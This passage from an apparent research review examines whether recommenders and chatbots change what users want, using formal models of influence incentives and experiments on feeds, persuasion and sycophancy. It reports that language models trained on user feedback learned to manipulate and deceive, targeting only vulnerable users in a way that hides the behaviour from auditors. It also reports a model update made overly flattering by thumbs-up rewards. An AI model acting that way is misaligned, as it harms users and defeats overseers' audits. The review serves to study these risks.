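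All the students answered the survey at the same university, after their school exams, so neither marks nor a difference in setting can easily explain the result. Some may have given approved opinions out of caution, but students who had used the old textbooks had the same reason to be careful. The new textbooks may still have changed what students believed rather than what they wanted. A student who comes to approve of her government may want something new from a government, or she may want the same things as before and now think her government provides them. The second explanation is strong because textbooks are full of claims about how well institutions work, and it would also fit a reform that changed opinions more reliably than behaviour. The students at Peking University were unusually good at learning what their schools taught, so the reform may have had a different effect on others.

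In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020), Kosse, Deckers and colleagues studied elementary school children's willingness to help and consider other people. Children tended to be more prosocial if their families had a higher socioeconomic status, if their mothers spent more time with them and if their mothers were prosocial. These patterns alone could not show that the home caused the differences, because children may inherit such tendencies. The researchers therefore gave a randomly chosen group of the children a mentor for a year.

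The children with mentors became more prosocial than the control group, and the difference was still there at a two-year follow-up. Kosse and colleagues think such a programme could close the gap in prosociality between children from poorer and richer families.

This is the strongest evidence here that an outside party changed what people want. The mentors had gone by the time of the follow-up, so the children were not behaving well to please them. Nor can the result be explained by people leaving, as it might be in a company, where employees can resign. Sobel's explanation is also weak here, because the two groups lived in broadly similar circumstances once the programme was over. But a child who has spent a year with a kind and reliable adult may have learned to expect kindness from other people, and it is easier to be generous when you expect generosity in return. To rule this out, a researcher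 would have to ask the children what they expected of others, or watch them give when nobody could repay them.

### Can a principal plan on it?

Of these studies, the one on the purpose workshop comes closest to providing the figures on size and cost that the models of Akerlof and Kranton and of Kotsidis assume. Ashraf and colleagues estimate that each participant costs the company 1,119 dollars, about 400 of it for lost working time and the rest for replacing the extra employees who leave. They estimate a return of 3.8 per cent if the improvement lasts one year and 72 per cent if it lasts two, though their formula appears to give about 56 per cent for two years. Either way, whether the workshop pays depends mostly on how long its effect lasts. The calculation also assumes that an employee whose rating rises by 2.5 per cent produces 2.5 per cent more.

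Unlike Akerlof and Kranton's firm, the company did not save on wages, and its bonuses went up. Ashraf and colleagues argue that an employer can't keep the whole gain from such a workshop, because workers keep their sense of purpose when they leave, which improves what they could get elsewhere.

The mentoring study followed children for two years, longer than Gneezy and Rustichini followed parents after the fine. But two years is too short to detect the crowding out in Kotsidis's model, which could take a generation to appear.

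A principal would also want to know in which direction people will change. Late pickups rose in Haifa, where an economist who took preferences as fixed would have predicted a fall, but an economist who then expected a rise in Asnières because of Haifa would also have been wrong. The Chinese government came closer to the result it planned, but it controlled the textbooks of whole provinces and faced far less competition for its pupils' attention than Hayek's producers face for their customers'. Even then, it changed what students said more reliably than what they did, which matters because a principal who tries to change preferences usually wants behaviour to change too.

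The workshop's results also depended on trust. The company had promised not to use what employees revealed about themselves or cut the pay of those who worked harder. Virginia Minni, one of the researchers, warned in Chicago Booth Review's *Purpose at Work Translates into Performance* (2026) that such programmes "can go the opposite way" if employees start to feel manipulated. An employer who copied the workshop to get more work for less pay might therefore reduce employees' effort.

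## When does an AI system gain by changing its users?

A company that runs a purpose workshop can calculate whether changing its employees is worth the cost, but a recommender system can change its users without anyone making that calculation. If users click more once they have changed, and training rewards clicks, then training favours policies that change users, even if the developers never intended it.

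### A model in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues, who imagined Alice and her diet assistant, built a model of when this happens. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. There is only one reward function and it never changes, which is the economists' fixed-preference assumption again. Carroll and colleagues replace this with a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

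- S, the possible states of the world, such as which videos an app has to offer and what the user has already watched.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states (her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences), each written θ.
- A, the actions open to the system, such as which video to show next.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the transition rule. It gives the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the system takes action a in state s while the person is in θ.
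- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ. It scores a step as the person would rate it in that cognitive state.

One action can therefore have two effects. Showing a video about a faked moon landing changes what the user has watched, and it may also change how she rates the next video. The same action can score high under one reward function and low under another. The five parts don't determine which score counts, so the system's designer has to choose. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible choices, and the most relevant here is the sum of the person's reactions as they occur.

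To say that a system has influenced someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that does nothing at every step, and use the resulting path of her cognitive states as the inaction baseline. A policy influences her if it makes any path more or less likely than it would be under the baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences her, so that the system can't get the top score without doing so.

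These definitions don't distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose a quarter of an app's users would take up conspiracy theories within a year even if the app did nothing. A policy that raised the share to 40 per cent would count as influencing them, and so would one that lowered it to 10 per cent. A feed also has to show something, so it is hard to say what doing nothing means. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably show it by default. They admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

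### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. Doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he stays one as long as the content keeps coming. If the system does nothing for a step, he goes back to his original state. His two reward functions are:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
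| Bob's changed preferences | −100 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues give these scores for another example, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise. They describe the two examples as mathematically identical.

Suppose the system maximises what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. It scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step and adds up the scores:

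R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , for as many steps as the horizon H.

This may sound like a good aim, since it amounts to keeping the person as satisfied as possible at every moment. Bob starts with his original preferences, so the first piece of conspiracy content scores −100. From then on he has his changed preferences, and each further piece scores 100. The totals are:

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy content |
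|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 |

Doing nothing earns 10H and constant influence earns 100H − 200, so influence wins from a horizon of 3. No mixture of the two actions beats the better column at any of these horizons. (An appendix table in the paper lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, which conflicts with the main text and cannot be right for horizons of 1 and 2.)

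Five steps of conspiracy content are worth −500 under Bob's original preferences. The real-time total uses those preferences only for the first step, because Bob no longer holds them by the second.

Carroll and colleagues argue that even correct scores don't show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. That conclusion assumes that a person's welfare is the sum of his scores over time, and that a score of 100 from the changed Bob means as much as a score of 100 from the original one. The original Bob also can't protect himself by objecting more strongly. If he rated conspiracy content at −1,000, the system would still gain by influencing him at horizons of 13 or more. He could lower his score further as the horizon grew, but then the changed Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the escalation would never end.

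In another example, the system gains by influencing a person who would rather be left alone, both before and after the influence changes her. Before the change, she scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Afterwards, she scores them at 25 and 20, but leaving her alone returns her to the state with the lower scores. Over five steps, doing nothing gives a total of 25, while influencing her four times and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85.

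Ann's later scores are her earlier ones plus 20. Nobody could have detected this constant from how she spent her evenings after the music course, but here it determines what the system does.

### Why recommenders come close to this objective

Training a recommender on engagement, such as clicks or minutes watched, avoids the problem of Ann's hidden constant because anyone can count it. But the count measures engagement rather than welfare, so a user who becomes restless and clicks on everything looks more satisfied than before.

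Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to maximising real-time reward. The reward for each step is the user's reaction at that step, which reflects her current preferences rather than those she had when she signed up. The training objective is to maximise the sum of these reactions over the horizon. The match depends on some simplifying assumptions. A user's history must reveal enough about her cognitive state, and people in the same state must tend to change in the same way, so that data from one user can help predict what will happen to another.

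A chatbot would have much the same objective if developers trained it to maximize the number of thumbs-up ratings over a whole conversation, with the user rating each reply as it came. As far as Carroll and colleagues knew in 2024, this was not common practice.

A system can learn to change its users without any intention to manipulate them, or even a separate representation of what they want. Suppose an app tries many sequences of videos, and by chance some users get three conspiracy videos in a row. If those users watch longer, training makes that sequence more likely. Training would do the same if they had watched longer because the picture was sharper.

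Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive broadly enough to include pure side effects. They imagine a system that earns reward only for acting at random, so its best policy ignores the user. If the random behaviour happens to change people compared with doing nothing, the objective still creates an influence incentive under this definition. A narrower definition by Everitt and colleagues excludes this case because the system gains nothing from the change.

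The difference matters to a developer who wants to prevent the change. If the change was a side effect, removing the content that caused it may be enough, but if it raised the score, training will still favour any other content that has the same effect.

### What a long enough horizon does

Bob's scores are made up, and with other scores the system might never gain by influencing him. Carroll and colleagues therefore prove a more general theorem. It applies to a finite DR-MDP in which nothing happens by chance and the person has two cognitive states, original and changed. She moves to the changed state only if the system takes a particular action, and she never moves back. The system must be able to reach a point where it can take that action.

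If some policy earns a higher long-run average of real-time reward per step once the person has changed than any policy can earn without ever changing her, then every best policy changes her, provided the horizon is long enough.

The proof works because the system gives up reward once, to change the user, and gains extra reward at every later step. Suppose the system gives up 50 points to change the user and then earns 10.1 points a step instead of 10. It makes up the loss after 500 steps. If a step is one video and the user watches 50 a day, that takes ten days. The same arithmetic applies to Akerlof and Kranton's firm when it pays for training, except that the firm has to do the calculation and decide whether to train.

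The theorem covers any change, good or bad, that makes a person easier to satisfy. A music app could benefit from teaching its listeners to enjoy more kinds of music, or from wearing down their standards until they accept anything.

The theorem gives no figure for the horizon it requires, which might be longer than most people keep using an app. The condition that the person never changes back is also demanding. If a new taste fades, the system has to keep giving up reward to maintain it, and may lose more than it gains. Bob changes back when the system stops influencing him, so the theorem does not apply to him. The system still gains by influencing him, which shows that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

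### Why a short horizon is no safeguard

A developer might respond by keeping the horizon short. Carroll and colleagues report that earlier researchers disagreed about this idea. Krueger and colleagues argued in 2020 for keeping systems myopic, so that they respond only to immediate reward. Others gave examples of influence with a horizon of a single step, and Chen suggested in a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues show that all of them could be right, because the horizon affects influence in different ways.

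A short horizon rules out influence that takes too long to complete. If a habit takes ten steps to build, a system with a horizon of five cannot finish building it within the period that counts. Other influence is possible straight away but lowers reward at first, as with Bob, and a short horizon leaves too little time to make up the loss.

With clickbait, the order is reversed, and the benefit comes before the loss. Users click on a misleading headline but come to trust the recommendations less. In a made-up example, a trusting user gives news a score of 5 and clickbait a score of 8. Clickbait leaves her disillusioned, and she then gives the next item a score of 1 if it is news, which restores her trust, and 0 if it is more clickbait.

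A system with a horizon of one step shows the trusting user clickbait, because clickbait scores 8 and news scores 5. It then shows the disillusioned user news, because news scores 1 and clickbait scores 0. It keeps alternating between the two, for an average score of 4.5 per item. If the system instead looks two steps ahead each time it chooses, it shows the trusting user news, because news followed by clickbait would earn 5 + 8 = 13, while clickbait followed by news would earn 8 + 1 = 9. At the next step it makes the same comparison and shows news again instead of the clickbait it had planned. The user therefore sees only news, and the average score rises to 5.

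The longer horizon helps here because clickbait eventually lowers the reward. Even then, a system that planned a single session of ten items would end with clickbait, since the user would lose trust only after the last item that counted toward the reward.

Lengthening a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait can make other kinds of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addiction in a hypothetical example from Carroll and colleagues. They built another example to show how irregular the relationship between horizon and influence can be. In it, influence is impossible with a horizon of 1, possible but not worthwhile from 2 to 5, worthwhile from 6 to 15, and not worthwhile from 16 on. They also construct a case in which influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction is best at every even one, though they don't expect to see anything like that in practice.

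It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. It looks myopic because it makes one choice at a time, but a three-minute video that users tend to follow with another 40 minutes of watching gets a high score, so the prediction already includes later viewing. The developers then repeatedly retrain the predictor on the sessions its choices produce. Carroll and colleagues show that each round improves the policy in the same way as a standard reinforcement learning method. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the best policy for the whole session. They trace the general point to Krueger and colleagues, who had warned that the way developers train a myopic system can accidentally reveal the value of influence to it. In practice, prediction errors,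 changing audiences and rules that keep a feed varied may weaken the effect.

### Would training find the influence?

The theorem and the examples describe the best policy for an objective, but training may not reach it. In Bob's case, doing nothing for five steps earns 50. The best sequence with one piece of conspiracy content earns −60, and the best with two earns 30. The total can exceed 50 only with three or more pieces, and three in a row earn up to 120. If training started from doing nothing and tried one small change at a time, the score would fall, and training might never reach the sequences that earn more than 50.

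A large recommender can discover this more easily because it can learn from the records of millions of users, some of whom will have watched several such videos in a row, by chance or because they looked for them. Whether training picks up the pattern depends on how common such sequences are in the data and how large the later gain is compared with the normal variation in people's viewing.

Carroll and colleagues also assume that every reward function is known, along with the rule by which people move from one to another. They say this strengthens their case that choosing a good objective is hard, since it is hard even with that knowledge. That is a fair point about choosing objectives, but it does not help anyone predict what a particular app will do. Without measurements of how people change, nobody can calculate whether influence starts to benefit the system after three videos or three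 thousand. Carroll and colleagues present their small examples as proof that such failures are possible, and they leave open whether real recommenders have learned to influence users in harmful ways over the long term.

### Can users push back?

A user who knows that an app learns from her behaviour can refuse things she wants to see less of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead the user has to look for refusing to be worthwhile.

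In his model, the deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive part determines how long she stays. The algorithm's objective is to maximise the time she spends. Each user first settles on a rule for when to engage, and the algorithm then responds as well as it can to those rules. The user's type is unknown to the algorithm at the start of a session, so it updates its estimate each time she engages or refuses.

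One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that calm music is worth 10 to her and keeps her listening for 10 minutes, while the singer is worth 8 and keeps her listening for 20. If she engages with whatever comes on, the algorithm gets more listening time by playing the singer. Calm music becomes the better choice for the algorithm only if she accepts the singer less than half the time, since half of 20 minutes is 10.

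If people like her are common among the app's users, following such a rule is enough, and the algorithm offers calm music from the start. If they are rare, it starts with the singer, and she has to refuse in order to show what she wants. The refusal costs her 8. After that she gets calm music, which is worth 2 more per item than the singer. Over N items she therefore gets 10(N − 1) if she refuses and 8N if she goes along, so refusing pays only if she looks more than five items ahead. In general, her horizon must exceed

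r_b / (r_b − r_a),

where r_b is the value to her of what she really wants and r_a the value of the tempting alternative. Shirali measures her horizon by how heavily she discounts later rewards. If a reward one item later is worth γ times as much to her as the same reward now, her horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.8 gives a horizon of five.

A user with a shorter horizon goes along with the algorithm and loses 2 on every item for as long as she listens. Moving first in the game does not prevent this. The closer the temptation is to what she really wants, the further ahead she has to look to resist it, though she also loses less per item if she gives in.

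A button for showing disinterest would make this easier, even if pressing it were a slight nuisance. In the model, she can then press the button and still listen to the singer almost half the time, because pressing it has already revealed what kind of user she is. If pressing it lowers her utility by 1, the first item brings her nearly 8 × 0.5 − 1 = 3 instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. The horizon would fall further if the button were less of a nuisance.

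These results assume the algorithm knows every user's rule and users know what each item is worth to them. A real user who is unsure why she keeps hearing the singer may refuse too little or refuse the wrong things. Shirali also suggests the same conflict could arise with a therapy chatbot if comforting replies prolong conversations but delay progress. Someone in distress may find it especially hard to think many conversations ahead.

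Shirali's model assumes that the user wants the same thing throughout the session, so it does not cover a system that changes her tastes. Its formula still suggests what such a change would do. If repeated listening raised the singer's value to her from 8 to 9, she would need to look 10 items ahead instead of 5. If it raised the value to 10, she would have no reason to refuse. Pushing back therefore works best before the user's tastes have moved far, but at that point she may not have noticed anything to push back against. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he would push back only if the system stopped showing him conspiracy theories.

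## How much have AI systems been shown to change people?

Bob is imaginary, so his case can't show whether any real system has changed what its users want. Researchers have measured three kinds of change. Most look at what people click on or choose while using a system. Some ask people for their opinions afterwards. Hardly any check whether people still want something different once the system has stopped influencing them.

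Suppose an app starts showing a man more cooking videos. He watches more of them, but perhaps only because there are more to watch. If he then says in a survey that he likes cooking more than he used to, he may be right, or he may just have cooking on his mind that week. If he is still buying cookbooks a year after deleting the app, that is much stronger evidence that his preference changed, though he may only have discovered a taste he always had.

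### Simulated users

Much of the early work used simulated users, whose preferences researchers can read directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represented each user's taste and each item as a compass bearing. An item scored higher the closer its bearing was to the user's. Users' tastes followed a rule adapted from Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences, drifting towards whatever tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. All users started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users behave more predictably near 80 and 270 degrees, which created an incentive for a recommender to move them there.

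They then trained one recommender to look only at the next click and another to maximise engagement over a long horizon. A third had a long horizon too, but also earned reward for content that users would have liked under their initial preferences, or under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The random recommender stood in for the inaction baseline. The same viewing gets very different scores depending on whose preferences do the scoring:

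| Preferences used to score the content | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with the extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its content had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The extra terms prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, although the researchers call the loss slight.

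Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to predict how simulated users would change, using only what those users had seen and chosen. The model overestimated how well the long-horizon recommender would do, but still ranked it below the one with the extra terms. A company could in principle run the same check on its own records before launching a recommender. It would have to assume a rule for how people choose among the items shown to them, and nobody knows how well the method would work on real people. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

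Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles in turn, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing articles from the other side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a right-wing user clicks on half of the right-wing articles and a tenth of the left-wing ones, and that seeing one left-wing article raises the chance of clicking on a right-wing one to 55 per cent. By opening with a left-wing article instead of a right-wing one, the recommender loses 0.4 clicks on average, but it gains 0.05 clicks on each of the 29 right-wing articles that follow, or 1.45 in total. The simulated recommender learned to exploit its users' polarisation in this way.

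Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition of exploitation is narrower than the DR-MDP model's definition of an influence incentive. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something other than what it would have learned to recommend from the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect users' later interests. This excludes changes in users' interests that are only side effects of the recommendations. Their simulation shows that an ordinary learning method can find such a strategy if one exists. Whether one exists depends on how people react to opposing views, and Evans and Kasirzadeh built a simplified version of that reaction into the simulation, based on studies of polarisation on social media.

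In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would find one vulnerable user on average, and more than a third of the time would find none.

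### What people watch

Real recommenders produce a lot of data on choices. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 per cent, days with any viewing by 0.21 per cent and the number of different titles people played by 1.2 per cent. Viewing also shifted a little from the most popular 5 per cent of titles towards moderately popular ones.

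These effects are small partly because both groups had a good recommender, and the experiment compares only two months of improvements. It measures only choices. The researchers, who all worked for Netflix, explain the results with a model in which viewers' tastes stay fixed and the recommender gets better at predicting them. The gains in viewing held steady or grew over the 60 days. The improvements Netflix kept adding throughout are enough to explain this, though it would also happen if the recommender were slowly changing people's tastes.

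In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated the overall effect of Netflix's recommendations by fitting a statistical model to the choices of two million American subscribers among about 7,000 titles. They estimate that engagement would fall by 16 per cent if Netflix recommended titles at random, 12 per cent if it recommended the most popular ones, and 4 per cent if it returned to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier.

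They also asked why people who get a recommendation for a title are so much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. About 51 per cent of the gap arises because Netflix recommends the title to people who were keener on it anyway. Another 42 per cent arises because a recommendation affects those people more than it would affect others. The remaining 7 per cent is the effect a recommendation would have on a user chosen at random. By this estimate, the recommender works mostly by finding receptive viewers. The figures depend on the model, although its predictions of which titles viewers would substitute for one another agreed fairly well with a separate randomised experiment.

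A viewer who watches a second thriller after her first may have acquired a taste for thrillers, or she may always have liked them. Zielnicki and colleagues model a viewer's preferences as depending on everything she has watched, but they focused more on predicting how preferences evolve than on separating these two explanations. Both Netflix studies therefore provide evidence about what viewers choose, but don't establish whether their tastes have changed.

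### When the intervention ends but the feed stays different

An experiment on a Chinese short-video app seems at first to show influence that outlasted its cause. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a spring 2022 campaign meant to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips reminding viewers that it was late. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the app ranked these clips slightly higher for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for a user once they had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

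Users in the boosted group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app at night that week and 2.18 per cent more time on it overall. Only 18 per cent of them had received a clip, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. If the experiment worked only through the clips, night-time use nearly doubled among the people who saw one because of the experiment. That is surprising for a single video of less than 30 seconds, and the researchers themselves call the effects unusually large.

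Their explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity content and rarely showed them any, so it couldn't correct the estimate. The boost made it show them more, and when they responded, it changed their feeds. In the following eight weeks, these users received a larger share of videos about games, anime and sport, and a smaller share about books and cars. In general, a category gained more if it had tended to appear in the same feeds as celebrity content.

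Luo and colleagues considered whether the clips had instead acted as advertisements and made people keener on celebrities. If so, people should have become more willing to watch what the app offered, mainly in categories close to celebrity content. But their willingness rose slightly across almost all categories, with no clear link to celebrities. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking did not cover, stayed the same. The researchers also report that feeds changed most for users with moderate earlier exposure to celebrity videos, as their explanation predicts, but the differences between groups are small enough that they could be due to chance.

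Eight weeks after the campaign, night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher, while the effect on total use had faded. The boost had ended, but these users still had different feeds, which may explain why their behaviour still differed. The experiment therefore shows a change in choices over a fairly long period, but doesn't show a change in preferences that persists after exposure ends. If its authors are right, the main change was in the recommender's estimate of what people liked.

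### What people say they think

Experiments on social media have also measured political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one for consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but over three months the researchers detected no change in how polarised they were or in other key political attitudes.

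Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues, but their party support did not shift. Users who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after turning it off. Finding no effect from turning an algorithm off therefore doesn't show that turning it on had no effect. As with the sleep reminders, part of what lasted was a change to the feed, so it is hard to say how much the users themselves had changed.

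Conversations give an AI system a more direct way to change opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, some of whom took part in several conversations. The team came mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the first three experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. Compared with that group, agreement rose by these amounts:

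| Persuader | Rise in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

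The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and that number predicted persuasion very closely across all the groups. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

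If people changed their minds because they heard more claims, the most natural reading is that their beliefs changed. A man who hears a dozen reasons to think a road charge will cut traffic may come to support it while caring about traffic, money and fairness as much as before. An experimenter could check this by asking what he expects the charge to do.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years gave about 7 pence more than the control group. Those who had talked to the AI system, which the researchers had instructed to explain what a donation achieves, gave about 21 pence more than the control group. Again, people could have given more because they now thought a pound would do more good, without caring more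 about children.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, typically ten months after their conversation, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

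The remaining 1.9 points are the best evidence here that an AI system's influence can outlast contact with it. Nobody was still adjusting these people's feeds, and after so long they had little reason to please the researchers. However, the evidence is about opinions, and it comes from conversations of a few minutes with an unfamiliar AI system. It is unknown whether daily conversations over a year would have a larger combined effect, or whether each new effect would fade like the first.

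### Flattery and repeated use

In persuasion experiments, researchers tell the AI system what to argue for. But developers can accidentally train a system to be sycophantic, or to tell users what they want to hear, without any such instruction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the training that had limited sycophancy. Williams and Carroll had described the danger of training on such ratings months earlier.

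In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who trained on their ratings would get a more sycophantic model. The experiment measured opinions and intentions right after the conversation, and these can change without a change in values. A woman who now thinks her sister started the quarrel may still value her sister as much as before.

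Studies of repeated use are harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomised whether participants typed or talked and which topics they discussed, but participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

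### Tastes that people already had

Even a lasting change in what someone seeks out may not be a change in her preferences. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer whose true tastes never change but who doesn't know them. She estimates them from experience, as a statistician would, and a provider decides which goods she experiences together. Her enjoyment at time t is

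u_t = α + x_t·β + ε_t.

Here x_t describes what she consumed, β is how much she truly likes each component, α is a known baseline, and ε_t is random variation in her enjoyment.

Suppose a viewer gets 1 unit of enjoyment from a certain actor and 4 from car chases, but believes it is the other way round. A film with both gives her 5, exactly as she expected, so she learns nothing, however many such films she watches. If the app then shows her a film with car chases but not the actor, she expects 1 and gets 4. From then on she looks for car chases. An observer would see her choices change after the recommendations did, and the change would last and carry over to other apps. It would therefore pass Bowles's check, even though in the model her preferences never changed.

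A provider can also use this to keep a viewer mistaken. It can keep offering films with both components, or make it hard to tell which component caused a pleasant surprise, so that she credits one she already overrates. A provider that knows nothing about her tastes can slow her learning most reliably by serving the combinations that already dominate her history, and speed it up fastest by offering their components separately. Della Lena and colleagues offer no data on how often any of this happens.

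The model does offer a way to separate discovery from a change of taste. When a viewer is discovering her tastes, her expectations change but she enjoys the same film about as much as before, whereas a change of taste should alter the enjoyment itself. Researchers could ask people how much they expect to like something before they try it and how much they liked it afterwards, and repeat this over months with similar items. None of the Netflix, short-video or persuasion experiments did this. Luo and colleagues also explain their result by discovery, but in their account the recommender, rather than the users, learned what the users liked.

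### Answers that change by themselves

People also change their answers when no AI system is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the details in a different order. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the choice was difficult.

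Some of this was probably inattention, but not all of it. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and the models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Some people used fewer factors over time. Researchers who surveyed chatbot users before and after a month of use, with no control group, could easily mistake such drift for the chatbot's influence.

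Drift in people's answers can't explain the results of the randomised experiments, since it should affect the treatment and control groups alike. But it makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose 15 per cent of a control group give a different answer the second time, and an AI system raises the figure to 18 per cent in the treatment group. With 400 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so an effect of 3 points could easily be chance. With 5,000 in each group, the standard error is about 0.7 points and the effect would be clear.

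### An experiment that could show a lasting change

Researchers have shown that AI systems change what people choose while using them, and can change what people say they think. In one case, the change in what people said was detectable about ten months later. Researchers haven't shown a lasting change in anyone's values, but this is weak evidence that no such change occurs, because the experiments weren't designed to find one.

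A better experiment could build on the kind of trial that Netflix already runs. A music app could randomly assign new users to a recommender trained for long-term listening, a version trained with the extra terms that Carroll and colleagues tested, or random selections. Music is a good place to start because a change of taste would do little harm. Before the trial, researchers would use a model of how listeners change to predict which tastes the first recommender would encourage. If listeners' tastes shifted in that direction, and shifted less under the second recommender, that would suggest that the training objective was responsible.

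After six months, the influence would have to stop completely. Everyone would then choose from the same fixed catalogue for several more months, preferably in another app. Giving everyone the same recommender would not be enough, because it would use their different histories to give them different feeds, as happened after the sleep reminders. Listeners would rate how much they expected to enjoy each piece, and then how much they did. If two groups had different expectations but ranked the pieces alike after hearing them, the recommender would have affected only what they knew about their tastes. If they still ranked the pieces differently, discovering existing tastes would be a poor explanation. Stigler and Becker could still reply that one group had merely become more skilled at listening to some kinds of music, and ratings alone could not refute them.

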